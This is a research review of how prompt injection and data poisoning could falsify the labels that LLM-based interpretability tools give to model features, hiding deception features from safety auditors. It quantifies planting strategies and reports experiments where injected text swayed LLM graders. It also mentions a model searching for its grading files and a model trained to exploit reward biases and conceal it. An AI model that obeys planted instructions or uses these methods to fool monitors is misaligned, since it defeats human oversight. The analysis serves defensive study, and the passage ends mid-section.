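# Prompt Injection and Data Poisoning Attacks on LLM-Based Interpretability Tools

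## How language models explain other models, and what text they read

Automated interpretability uses one language model, the *explainer*, to describe in ordinary words what the internal parts of another, the *target model*, respond to. Researchers turned to it because a large language model has far more internal parts than people can examine by hand. They collect passages of text that activate one part of the target model, show them to the explainer, and ask it what the passages have in common. The explainer's description is called a *label*.

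The passages usually come from large collections of text, much of it written by strangers on the web, and someone who controls some of that text may be able to make a label false. Suppose a developer is checking a new model before release, and one of its internal features becomes active whenever the model deceives somebody. The explainer sees forty passages on which the feature was active, and all forty, by accident or by somebody's design, are about poker players bluffing. A competent explainer will write something like "bluffing in card games". An auditor who searches the labels for "deception" will then miss the feature. If the feature becomes active while the model is talking to a customer about a refund, the label will make that look like noise. A *reassuring label* is a false label that makes a safety-relevant feature look harmless.

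The case is hypothetical, but its elements exist. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found features in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet for secrecy, for treacherous turns, and for biding time and hiding strength. They had too many features to inspect, so they used search methods, and reported that automatically written labels made all of these methods much more effective. Real audits now use features too. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the document that reports the model's safety tests) describes an episode flagged by a "strategic manipulation" feature, which became active while the model searched a filesystem for the files that would grade its work. Anthropic had chosen which features to monitor mainly by comparing matched texts with and without a concept, so a false label would not necessarily have hidden this one. An auditor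 who finds features by searching their labels has less protection against false labels.

### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long vector of numbers for each token, called the *activation*. Early attempts at labeling focused on single neurons, each of which contributes one number to the vector. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) explains that these attempts went badly because most neurons become active in largely unrelated contexts. Researchers now work on the assumption that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, meaning a particular weighted combination of neurons. A *feature* is a neuron or direction that researchers treat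 as one unit of meaning.

The usual tool for finding such directions is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, the encoder computes how strongly feature $i$ is present in an activation $x$, and the decoder adds the features back together:

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(W^{\text{enc}}_i \cdot x + b^{\text{enc}}_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b^{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, W^{\text{dec}}_i$$

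ReLU turns negative values into zero, so a feature is either off or on to some degree. The vector $W^{\text{dec}}_i$ is the feature's direction. Training minimizes

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \|W^{\text{dec}}_i\|$$

averaged over many activations. The left-hand term penalizes a poor copy of the original. The right-hand term makes it costly to have many features on at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

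The largest SAE in *Scaling Monosemanticity* had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. Its reconstructions captured at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. The remaining variance belongs to no feature, so it gets no label. Most SAEs are smaller, typically with 16,384 to 262,144 features, according to Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) in *DECODE*. They describe SAEs as still the most widely adopted framework for this job and note that people who check features by hand usually manage about a hundred.

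Training an SAE gives each feature an index number and a direction but no name, so the name has to come from somewhere else.

### From a corpus to a label

Most later work builds on a method from OpenAI. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older model. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe the procedure in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of notes for a university class. The OpenAI team ran 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL, took the 20 on which a neuron was most active, and gave GPT-4 the tokens together with their activations. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation. A second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, then used only that explanation and some text to predict how active the neuron would be on each token. The explanation's score measured how closely these predictions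 matched the neuron's actual activations.

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, built an open version for SAE features. It is worth following in detail because Paulo and colleagues documented nearly every choice.

Their *probing corpus*, the collection of texts that supplies the evidence, was a sample of 10 million tokens from RedPajama-v2, a public dataset for training language models. They ran it through the target model in stretches of 256 tokens and recorded where and how strongly each SAE feature was active. Many features were rarely active. For an SAE with 131,000 features on Google's Gemma 2 9B, 30 percent of the features in an average layer were active no more than 200 times in the whole sample, and 15 percent were never active. For a feature that rare, the explainer may receive a fifth or more of all the evidence in the corpus, and a few unusual documents can supply much of that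 evidence.

Next, Paulo and colleagues chose the *activation exemplars*, the passages to show the explainer. Each feature got 40 exemplars of 32 tokens, or 1,280 tokens in total. When they took only the passages with the highest activations, the labels were concise and specific but fit the weaker activations badly. When they sampled evenly from ten levels of activation, the labels covered more cases but were sometimes too vague to be useful. They settled on sampling across levels. The choice also affects how exposed the label is to attack, because if only the strongest passages are used, the label depends entirely on whichever texts rank highest.

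The explainer was Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta. In the prompt, Paulo and colleagues instruct it to act as a careful AI researcher and concisely describe the pattern in the examples. They explain that special marks surround the tokens where the feature was active, and that it need not mention uninformative examples. The exemplars follow the instructions, each printed whole with its activation strengths listed after it. Bills and colleagues had supplied tokens with their activations. Paulo and colleagues preferred running text because they considered it more natural for a language model to read. It probably is, but it also means that any complete sentence in an exemplar reaches the explainer intact. The researchers' instructions and the passages written by strangers are tokens in the same prompt, distinguished only by wording and layout.

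By their estimate, labeling a million features this way costs about $200. At that price nobody is going to read the exemplars.

The method has changed little since. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a run that used up to ten of the strongest exemplars and five more from each quarter of the activation range. Two open models, one from Qwen and one from Mistral, wrote labels and tested each other's. Some explainers receive the evidence in a different format. On one feature page on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features and their labels, the explainer works from lists of the tokens where the feature peaked, the tokens that came right after, and the output words that the feature makes more likely. It looks for a pattern in fragments such as "itt", "Sho" and "Pak", and it quotes the surrounding text to interpret them, so it also reads text written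 by strangers.

### How a label gets its score

An *explanation score* is a number for how well a label predicts where the feature is active. Bills and colleagues mostly used the *simulation score*, which is the Pearson correlation between the activations that the simulator predicts from the label and the real ones. With $a_t$ for the real activation on token $t$, $s_t$ for the predicted one, and bars for averages,

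$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(s_t - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2 \sum_t (s_t - \bar s)^2}}$$

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the feature, and 0 means they do not track it at all. Here is an invented example with five tokens, a deception feature and three candidate labels.

| Token | Real activation | Predicted from "deceiving someone" | Predicted from "past-tense verbs" | Predicted from "money" |
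|---|---|---|---|---|
| She | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| lied | 8 | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| about | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| money | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| **Simulation score** | | **0.99** | **0.97** | **−0.32** |

For the correct label, both columns average 2. The products of the deviations sum to 54 and the squared deviations sum to 48 and 62, so the score is 54 divided by the square root of 48 × 62, or 0.99. The label "money" fails, as it should. But "past-tense verbs" scores almost as well as the correct label, because the word about lying in this sentence is a past-tense verb. Only a different text, such as one where somebody walked home or somebody is lying right now, would distinguish the two labels. The score therefore depends on the test passages as much as on the label, and anyone who influences the passages has some influence over the score.

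EleutherAI illustrates the same weakness with a feature that is active on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, but it can still get a high correlation because the simulator marks every "stop", including all those where the feature is active. This happens partly because simulation takes a lot of compute, so researchers run it on few passages and favor those where the feature is strongly active.

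Paulo and colleagues therefore added tests that need less compute and use a label to classify text. In *detection*, a language model reads the label and a passage and decides whether the feature is active in the passage. In *fuzzing*, some of the passage's tokens are marked, and the model decides whether the feature is active on them. Neuronpedia computes the fuzzing score as the average of two rates: how often the model correctly recognizes active cases, and how often it correctly rejects inactive ones. Random guessing scores 0.5. Neuronpedia's settings specify 100 active passages, ten from each of ten activation levels, and 100 inactive ones. Paulo and colleagues compared the scores with human ratings of 81 labels and found rank correlations of 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection, which is only decent agreement.

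GPT-4's neuron labels are often inaccurate even when nobody is attacking them. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 of the GPT-2 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8, but that the vast majority scored poorly. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) treated each GPT-4 label as a claim that the neuron is active on all texts about a concept and on no others, and found high error rates even among the most confident labels. Later explainers and SAE features do better than GPT-4 did on neurons, but their labels are still imperfect, which makes an attacker's false label harder to notice.

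Kim and colleagues also note that there are no known correct labels to compare against. One language model writes the label, another grades it, and a low score could mean that the explainer is bad or that the feature has no clear meaning. Like the explainer, the grader reads corpus passages written by strangers.

### Tools that read activations directly

Two newer kinds of explainer skip the exemplars and work from the activation itself.

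An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start from a copy of the target model. They write a prompt that contains a question and a row of placeholder tokens, one for each activation they want to ask about. Early in the oracle's processing, they add each activation $v_i$ to the oracle's own state $h_i$ at the matching placeholder, scaled to the same size:

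$$h_i' = h_i + \|h_i\| \frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}$$

The oracle then answers in words, which it learns to do from about a million training examples of three kinds. Some are questions about a system prompt the target had seen (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). Some are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a text is positive in tone. In the rest, the oracle predicts up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activation in the original text.

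In a test of hidden knowledge, the oracle had to name a secret word that other researchers had trained models to hint at but never state. It named the word 21 percent of the time, against 4 percent for the best earlier method that looks inside the model, even though it had not been trained on activations from those models. However, Anthropic concedes in a companion post that an oracle may piece together a conclusion the target model never drew, or make up a plausible one.

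A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) needs no questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together. The *verbalizer* receives one activation $h$ and writes a text $z$ of up to a few hundred tokens. The *reconstructor* sees only that text and has to produce the activation again. Their joint objective is the reconstruction loss, the average squared distance between the original and the copy:

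$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - \text{AR}(z)\|^2$$

where AR stands for the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement: it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training shifts it toward those from which the reconstructor made the better copy. To compare runs, the researchers use the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

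$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2}$$

The denominator is the error from guessing the average activation $\bar h$ every time. If that error is 1.0 and the NLA's error is 0.3, the FVE is 0.7. A perfect copy scores 1, and an NLA that does no better than guessing the average scores 0.

This objective does not require the text to be readable or true. The text is readable because, before the main training, both models train on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of text snippets. This step alone brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. The finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8, and their output kept the summaries' style of short paragraphs with topic headings. It also contains false claims at a substantial rate.

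Neither tool receives the passage that the target model read, so a planted sentence cannot reach it directly, as it can reach an exemplar-based explainer. However, an oracle that can learn to predict the preceding tokens must be getting some of the original wording from the activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues observed that NLA explanations sometimes quote sentences from the context verbatim. Words from a document can therefore pass through the target model's activations into a description that another model will read.

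### What an auditing agent does with the output

That other model is often an *auditing agent*, a language model that uses tools to investigate a target model on its own. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built one from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and used it to investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted flaw. The target's training data included synthetic documents about a made-up research paper on the biases of reward models, the systems that grade a model's answers during training. Further training taught the target to exploit those biases, such as higher grades for recipes with chocolate, and to hide that it was doing so.

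In a typical successful run, the agent chats with the target until the target gives an odd answer, such as one that puts chocolate in a dish that does not call for it. The agent then applies the NLA to the tokens of that answer and finds descriptions that mention known reward model biases. It forms a hypothesis, tests it with more questions and writes a report, which Claude Opus 4.6 grades. Agents with an NLA could find the root cause without access to the target's training data. SAE features did not reliably help, because they revealed individual quirks, such as the chocolate, but not the idea that connected them.

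An agent like this uses the explainer's text as evidence when choosing its next step. A false description can lead it to investigate the wrong thing, and a reassuring one can make it stop too early. The monitoring of Claude Mythos Preview had a comparable step. After features flagged transcripts, a pipeline built on Claude grouped them and removed groups where a feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model merely reading about the concept. People then reviewed the most concerning groups by hand. The filter makes sense because features do become active on mere mentions, but anything that made a real case look like a mere mention would cause the filter to remove it before a person saw it.

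### An order and a misleading example

Text can mislead an explainer in two ways. *Indirect prompt injection* places text in material that a model will read as data, and the model follows that text as an instruction. *Data poisoning* plants examples in a dataset to change what people or models learn or measure from it.

One exemplar for the deception feature might be a passage in which a seller hides a fault from a buyer. An attacker could carry out a prompt injection by adding a sentence that instructs any model reading the passage to report some harmless pattern. The seller still lies in the passage, so an explainer that ignored the added sentence would write the right label. In a poisoning attack, the attacker could instead move the lie to a poker table and get enough similar passages into the corpus that poker fills most of the forty places. The explainer would then do its job properly,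 and every exemplar would activate the feature, but the label would be wrong because the sample is lopsided.

In principle, an injection needs only one exemplar that the explainer obeys, whereas one poker passage among forty would change very little. A filter that looks for commands could catch the injected passage but not the poisoned one, which contains no command. Scoring should also separate the two attacks. An explainer that obeyed an order might label the feature "money", and that label would score poorly on ordinary test passages, as it did in the table, unless those passages also contained an order for the grader. A label produced by poisoning may score about as well as "past-tense verbs" did, because in many pipelines the test passages come from the same corpus as the exemplars, where poker is just as overrepresented.

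Poisoning can also happen earlier, in the data used to train the target model, the SAE or the oracle. The exemplars may then be a fair sample even though the poisoning has already changed what they describe.

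## Who could tamper with an explainer, and what they would need

Writing the label as a formula makes it easier to find every place where someone could interfere. Let $D$ be the probing corpus and $d$ a passage in it. The target model, with weights $\theta$, computes an activation $h_\theta(d)_t$ for each token $t$ of the passage, and the SAE's encoder $f_i$ reads off how strongly feature $i$ is present. The passage counts as being as active as its most active token:

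$$a_i(d) = \max_t f_i\big(h_\theta(d)_t\big)$$

A selection rule $S_k$ uses these values to pick $k$ exemplars from the corpus, and the explainer $E$, with weights $\psi$, writes the label $\ell_i$:

$$\ell_i = E_\psi\big(p,\; S_k(D, a_i),\; m_i\big)$$

Here $p$ is the researchers' prompt and $m_i$ is metadata, meaning any other information the explainer receives about the feature, such as a list of its strongest tokens.

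*Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features* (Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng, 2023) similarly treats the label of a neuron in an image model as a function of the probing data and the neuron's response to it. The paper gives the hypothetical example of an auditor who looks for neurons that respond to particular skin colors. The auditor cannot collect test images for every task and so accepts the developer's. A developer whose model is biased therefore has a reason to tamper with the images.

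Researchers normally choose the prompt and the selection rule themselves. Everything else on the right-hand side can come from outside: the corpus $D$, the data that shaped $\theta$, the SAE that supplies $f_i$, the data that shaped $\psi$, and the metadata. The label $\ell_i$ also becomes an entry point if another model reads it. An activation oracle or an NLA reads $h_\theta(d)$ directly, so there is no selection step and the explainer's training matters more.

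### Where each part comes from

The corpus is the easiest target for strangers to reach. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) lists the source texts of sixteen studies that describe the parts of language models. Nine of the studies used large, general collections of mostly web text, such as C4, FineWeb and the Pile.

One of the nine, *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), used text typed by members of the public. It labeled 458,752 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct using ten billion tokens of FineWeb and all of *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), a set of one million conversations that 210,479 people held with chatbots on a public website. The collectors released the text unprocessed and deliberately kept the unsafe conversations for safety researchers. Choi and colleagues took roughly the first 65 tokens of each conversation,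 which is mostly what the user typed first. Any of those users could have placed a sentence where the explainer might read it. None could have targeted this model, though, because the collection ended in August 2023, nearly a year before Meta released Llama 3.1.

The same pipeline also shows why a held-out test may miss planted text. Choi and colleagues split the corpus into three equal parts, drew exemplars from one, and scored the labels on the 20 most active passages and five random ones from another. If an attacker had planted 120 passages that activated one neuron very strongly, about 40 would have landed in each part. They would have filled both the exemplars and the top 20 places in the test.

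Poisoning through web pages takes more steps. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated posts to estimate how often a comment on somebody else's page ends up in a training corpus. Of 181,857 crawled pages, 3.4 percent had a comment section. Text extraction preserved 71.9 percent of the inserted comments, and 5.5 percent of the remaining pages passed the quality and language filters. Multiplied together, these rates imply that 0.13 percent of crawled pages would carry a comment into the corpus. The attacker cannot choose which pages get through, so 40 surviving passages would take about 30,000 attempts.

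That estimate is for training corpora, and a probing corpus is often a small sample of a training corpus. If researchers keep one document in a thousand, an outsider needs about 30 million attempts to get the same 40 passages into the probing corpus. This second round of sampling is probably a bigger obstacle for an outsider than the filters.

Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed repeated instructions but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims. If probing corpora were rewritten the same way, misleading examples would survive better than instructions.

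Real tampering has already reached these collections, although it was aimed at model training, not explainers. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced the output of tools that opponents of AI use against web crawlers, and found 564 documents from these tools in Common Crawl, the public web archive behind many corpora, and one in FineWeb. The study also tested a service that feeds crawlers deliberately faulty code. About two-thirds of the service's files had defects such as broken logic, yet 93.6 percent of its files passed a public filtering pipeline, compared with 95.0 percent of real code. The filters evidently check a document's form rather than its correctness.

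An outside attacker with a little money has better options than comments. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) describes taking over expired web addresses that a dataset still points to, and editing Wikipedia just before someone takes a snapshot of it. The first method could have poisoned 0.01 percent of two large image datasets for about $60, according to Zhang and colleagues.

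The target's training data and the SAE both affect the label through $a_i$. Changing either may change which passages activate the feature, and therefore the exemplars, even if no one has tampered with the corpus. The SAE often comes from a third party. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) considers a publisher who tampers with an SAE before an auditor downloads it. Its backdoor changes what the target model writes but leaves the encoder unchanged, so the choice of exemplars stays the same.

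Metadata depends on the tool. One method on Neuronpedia gives the explainer 24 tokens around the feature's peak, the peak token itself, and the ten output words the feature promotes most. The output words come from the weights of the model and the SAE, so a web author cannot alter them, but someone who supplies the model or the SAE can.

Many pipelines use a general-purpose model as the explainer without further training, so the explainer's training data is easy to overlook. Choi and colleagues trained theirs on labels from earlier rounds, keeping the highest-scoring candidate for each neuron. A false label that scored well could therefore enter the next explainer's training data. NLAs depend even more on this kind of data, because their training starts from another model's descriptions of text. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, trained one on deliberately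 false descriptions. It reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for the normal version, although 99.3 percent of its claims were implausible. Over 90 percent of the normal version's claims were also implausible, so this small NLA was a poor explainer to begin with. Even so, someone who checked only the FVE would have had little reason to suspect the version trained on false descriptions.

Finally, a label could carry a message to the scorer along with its description, as Lermen and Kvapil (2023) pointed out in *Exploring the Robustness of Model-Graded Evaluations and Automated Interpretability*. They gave one hand-built example and did not run it through a full pipeline. Newer systems pass text between models more often. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), a coordinating model calls one agent to extract features and another to fetch exemplars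 and write an explanation, which it then revises in response to another model's criticism. If the explainer copied a planted sentence into its answer, that sentence would reach models that were never given the original passage.

### How many planted passages it takes

The selection rule determines how much influence an attacker gains from each passage they add to the corpus. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a feature is active on 10,000 natural passages, and an attacker adds 40 that activate it more strongly than any of those. If the pipeline shows the explainer the 40 passages with the strongest activations, every exemplar will be one the attacker planted.

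Now suppose the pipeline sorts all 10,040 passages by strength, divides them into ten bands of 1,004, and draws four at random from each. The planted passages all sit in the top band. The average number that the explainer sees is

$$4 \times \frac{40}{1004} \approx 0.16$$

and the chance that it sees at least one is

$$1 - \frac{964}{1004}\cdot\frac{963}{1003}\cdot\frac{962}{1002}\cdot\frac{961}{1001} \approx 0.15$$

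The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of planted passages, always assuming that they outrank the natural ones.

| Planted passages | Planted exemplars, 40 strongest | Planted exemplars, ten bands (average) | Chance of at least one, ten bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| 40 | 40 | 0.16 | 15% |
| 160 | 40 | 0.63 | 50% |
| 1,112 | 40 | 4 | 100% |
| 10,000 | 40 | 20 | 100% |

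Using bands therefore hinders an attacker who plants misleading evidence much more than one who plants an instruction, because misleading evidence has to fill most of the places, while an instruction may need only one. With bands, an attacker needs 10,000 misleading passages, as many as occur naturally, just to fill half the places. If the pipeline instead takes the strongest passages, a single passage is certain to get an instruction in front of the explainer. With bands, 40 passages give a 15 percent chance of doing so, and the explainer must then also obey the instruction.

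Whether a 15 percent success rate is enough depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who needs one particular deception feature mislabeled will probably fail. But one who only wants to waste an auditor's time could target a thousand features, with 40 passages each, and expect to get a planted exemplar into about 150 of them.

Sampling across bands is thus a partial defense, but it protects common features much better than rare ones. Suppose the feature is active on only 200 natural passages and the attacker again adds 40. Each band now holds 24 passages. The planted ones fill the top band and two-thirds of the next, so they supply between six and seven of the 40 exemplars on average. That may not be enough to mislead an explainer through the examples alone, but it is far more than an attacker needs to slip an instruction into the explainer's prompt.

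Many SAE features are rare. In Paulo and colleagues' pipeline, fewer than 60 features are active on any one token. The dictionary has 131,000 features, so the average feature is active on fewer than 4,600 of the 10 million tokens in their sample. The 10,000 passages in the illustration were therefore higher than is typical.

An instruction also has to fit into the exemplar. The comments that Graf and colleagues tested averaged 37.5 words, too long for Neuronpedia's 24-token exemplars or the 32-token ones that Paulo and colleagues use. Other tools leave more room. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the explainer ten documents on which a feature is active and ten on which it is not, and tells it to look beyond the marked tokens. A planted document would not need to activate anything to appear among the inactive ten, but it would be unlikely to be selected, because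 almost every document in the corpus is a candidate.

### Predicting what activates a feature

The illustration assumed that the attacker's 40 passages outrank all natural text. This assumption greatly favors the attacker, and it is the one most likely to fail in practice. Anyone can guess that text about deceit will activate a deception feature, but it is harder to guess which passage will activate it more strongly than thousands of others.

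If the weights are open, an attacker can download the model and its SAE, run a candidate passage through both, and measure $a_i(d)$ instead of guessing it. Even without a download, visitors to Neuronpedia can run their own text through a model and search 50 million features for the ones that text activates most. A feature page there for Google's Gemma 2 2B lists the corpus, the sample size (16,384 passages of 128 tokens each), the labeling method and the explainer. Neuronpedia publishes these details so that other researchers can check and reproduce the labels, and it would be a loss if it stopped. But an attacker can also use them to learn which corpus to target and how much text a planted passage would compete with to become an exemplar.

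Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) provide the best measurement of what an attacker can do with a model's weights, in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*. They used the weights of open models to search for a single-token change to a short text that would switch a chosen SAE feature on or off. They succeeded with over 60 percent of the features they selected, and with about 90 percent when the aim was to switch a feature off. When they instead had a language model replace one word with a synonym, none of the selected features switched. The attack's success therefore depends on searching with the weights, and an outsider who only rewords a text should not expect similar results.

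This evidence comes from an interpretability tool, but it concerns activations, not labels, and does not fully support the illustration. Switching a feature on is easier than making it activate more strongly than it does on any natural passage. Li and colleagues also measured the feature at the end of a short text to which they had added a fixed phrase. A probing pipeline splits documents by token count, so the words before a planted sentence may differ from those the attacker tested it with.

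Closed models are even harder to target. The edits that Li and colleagues found on one model lost much of their effect on others. The researchers could test this transfer only on the overall pattern of active features, because a feature in one model has no exact counterpart in another. Someone who writes web pages today, hoping to mislabel a feature in next year's unreleased model, has to guess by topic because, unlike the model's developer, they know neither the model nor the SAE.

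### Cooperative and adversarial settings

The people with the most access may also have the most to gain from tampering. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two settings for explanations. In a cooperative setting, such as engineers debugging their own model, everyone wants the explanation to be as informative as possible. In an adversarial setting, the provider and the recipient have opposing interests. For example, a bank may have to explain why it refused a loan to an applicant who could use the explanation to challenge the refusal. Many different explanations fit the same decision, so the bank can choose one that is hard to contest. An outside examiner can at best check that the explanation is consistent with the decision. The paper concludes that such explanations cannot provide the transparency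 that lawmakers want.

They were writing about methods that explain one decision at a time from a table of personal data. Li and colleagues applied the distinction to SAEs and noted that most of the promising results came from cooperative settings. The argument applies only partly to SAE labels. They are ambiguous in the same way, as "past-tense verbs" and "deceiving someone" were in the scoring example. But a label also predicts where the feature will be active on new text, so an auditor who has the target model and the SAE can test it on passages the developer has never seen. An auditor who must accept the developer's corpus, or the finished labels, is in much the same position as the loan applicant.

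Planted web text complicates the distinction because an outsider may want a false label even when the developer and auditor both want an accurate one. A lab that uses explainers only on its own models is in the standard cooperative setting, but an outsider can still attack it through its corpus. The explainer model could itself be the adversary, in which case a second copy of it would be a poor judge of its labels.

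Attackers also differ in their goals. Besides a false or reassuring label, an attacker may want a *missing label*, where the explainer never gets usable evidence about a feature, or *wasted audit effort*, where alarming labels on harmless features keep the auditor busy. The crawler tools that Zhang and colleagues traced include "tarpits", which trap a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages and are the nearest working analogue of wasted audit effort.

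| Attacker | Access | Likely goal | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside web author | Can post pages and comments, but not choose which ones a corpus keeps; can measure activations only for open models | False label; wasted audit effort | Similar systems: comments can reach training corpora (Graf and colleagues, simulated); tarpit pages have reached them (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Data supplier | Chooses or edits documents for the probing corpus, or the training data of the target or the explainer | False or reassuring label | Interpretability tools: an NLA trained on false descriptions (Zhang and Turner); altered probing images changed most neuron labels in an image model (Srivastava and colleagues) |
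| Developer under audit | Controls the target model and its training data; may also supply the corpus, the SAE and the metadata | Reassuring or missing label | Interpretability tool: edits found with the weights switch SAE features off (Li and colleagues, no labels tested). Similar systems: the argument about loan decisions (Bordt and colleagues) |
| Publisher of an interpretability checkpoint | Controls the SAE, oracle or NLA until the auditor downloads it | False, reassuring or missing label | Interpretability tool: an SAE with a backdoor (Ahlers and colleagues, changes the target's behavior, not labels) |

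A missing label may be the easiest of these goals for a developer to achieve, because it requires no planted text. When Paulo and colleagues replaced their sample of RedPajama-v2 with a version of the Pile, which they considered closer to the SAE's training data, the share of features that were never active fell from 15 percent to 1 percent. No attack was involved, but the choice between two reputable public datasets determined whether about one feature in seven had any exemplars. A developer who supplies the corpus makes that choice for the auditor.

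## Experiments that place instructions in what an explainer or grader reads

An instruction planted in an explainer's input does harm only if the explainer follows it. No published experiment seems to have put an instruction inside an activation exemplar and measured the effect on the label. Researchers who study bad labels don't usually look for planted instructions either. Kim and colleagues' diagnostic system sorts features into five categories, none of which covers planted text. If an explainer followed an instruction to label a deception feature "money", a researcher using the system would probably mistake the attack for an ordinary error and file the feature under "missed context", Kim and colleagues' term for labels that leave out a shared topic or tone.

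Existing experiments all use systems similar to LLM-based interpretability tools, in which a language model grades answers, describes what a machine is doing, or summarizes a group of conversations.

### Graders that read instructions

Lermen and Kvapil ran the oldest of these experiments in 2023. They used OpenAI Evals, a public collection of tests in which one model can grade another's answers, and added instructions to the answers the grader would read.

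One test used ten prompts about fruit, half asking for a joke and half for plain facts, and had the grader rate the answers for humor from 1 to 5. Adding a request for a high mark raised GPT-3.5's average grade from 2.9 to 4.1. The request did not raise GPT-4's average, which went from 2.1 to 2.0, and in one case GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that the instruction was not part of the joke. A different injection made the grading look finished, then added an unrelated sum whose answer was 5, the top mark. With this injection, GPT-4 gave all ten items 5.0.

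Another test is closer to the problem of reassuring labels because its aim was to make deception look harmless. A model wrote deceptive plans in answer to 24 questions, then graded how deceptive each plan was, again from 1 to 5.

| Text added to the plan | Grade from GPT-3.5 | Grade from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.08 | 2.92 |
| Request for the lowest grade | 2.67 | 2.63 |
| Claim that the plan is not deceptive | 2.92 | 3.29 |
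| Change of task | 2.63 | 1.33 |

The change of task lowered GPT-4's grade almost to the bottom of the scale, but the false claim raised it. Lermen and Kvapil point out that a grader could reasonably count an injection as further evidence of deception. An attacker who targets a deception feature could face the same problem, because an exemplar that contains an order to misreport is itself an example of manipulation, and the explainer might label it that way. The experiment used 24 answers and a handful of injections, so the differences between the milder conditions may be noise.

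The third test used 15 arithmetic problems and only GPT-3.5. The grader's prompt had clear markers around the answer to be judged. Lermen and Kvapil added text to the question that asked the answering model to copy a passage into its answer. The passage imitated the markers, so the answer seemed to end early and a much easier problem to begin. The number of accepted answers rose from 8 to 14. Markers alone evidently gave little protection, and the passage reached the grader only because the answering model had copied it.

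The paper's only illustration about interpretability is the hand-built example mentioned earlier, which gives a false label to a neuron that responds to deceptive words. The label said that the neuron responds to Japanese culture and included a note about which activations the simulator should predict. GPT-4, acting as the simulator in a chat, predicted a high activation for the word "trick". A false label with such a note could therefore get a high explanation score. But the message passed from explainer to simulator, so the example gives no evidence on whether an explainer would follow instructions in the exemplars it reads. Anyone who read the label would also have seen the note. Lermen and Kvapil got GPT-4 to turn the note into a number code and to decode it in a new chat, but they did not test a coded note in a label. Kim and colleagues cite a later finding that language models can coordinate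 to produce deceptive feature labels.

Graders newer than GPT-3.5 and the original GPT-4 still follow planted instructions. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), an instruction to award full marks raised essay grades by an average of 6.43 points on a 27-point scale, and by as much as 16. The grading prompt had no protection, so this is close to a worst case. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) covers five grader models, some of them small. An attack that searched for effective wording succeeded up to 73.8 percent of the time, and attacks transferred between open models at rates of 50.5 to 62.6 percent. An attacker who does not know which explainer will read a passage could therefore develop an attack on a different model and still expect some success.

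A grade is probably easier to change than a label. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) tested injections in scientific papers that language models were reviewing. With Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer, one wording of the injection raised the score of every paper that had originally scored below 8, but the written remarks became less negative in only 27.8 percent of those reviews. Because a label consists entirely of written text, results from graders may overstate the risk to an explainer and apply more directly to the model that scores its labels, which often has to answer only yes or no.

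### Explainers that narrate a machine

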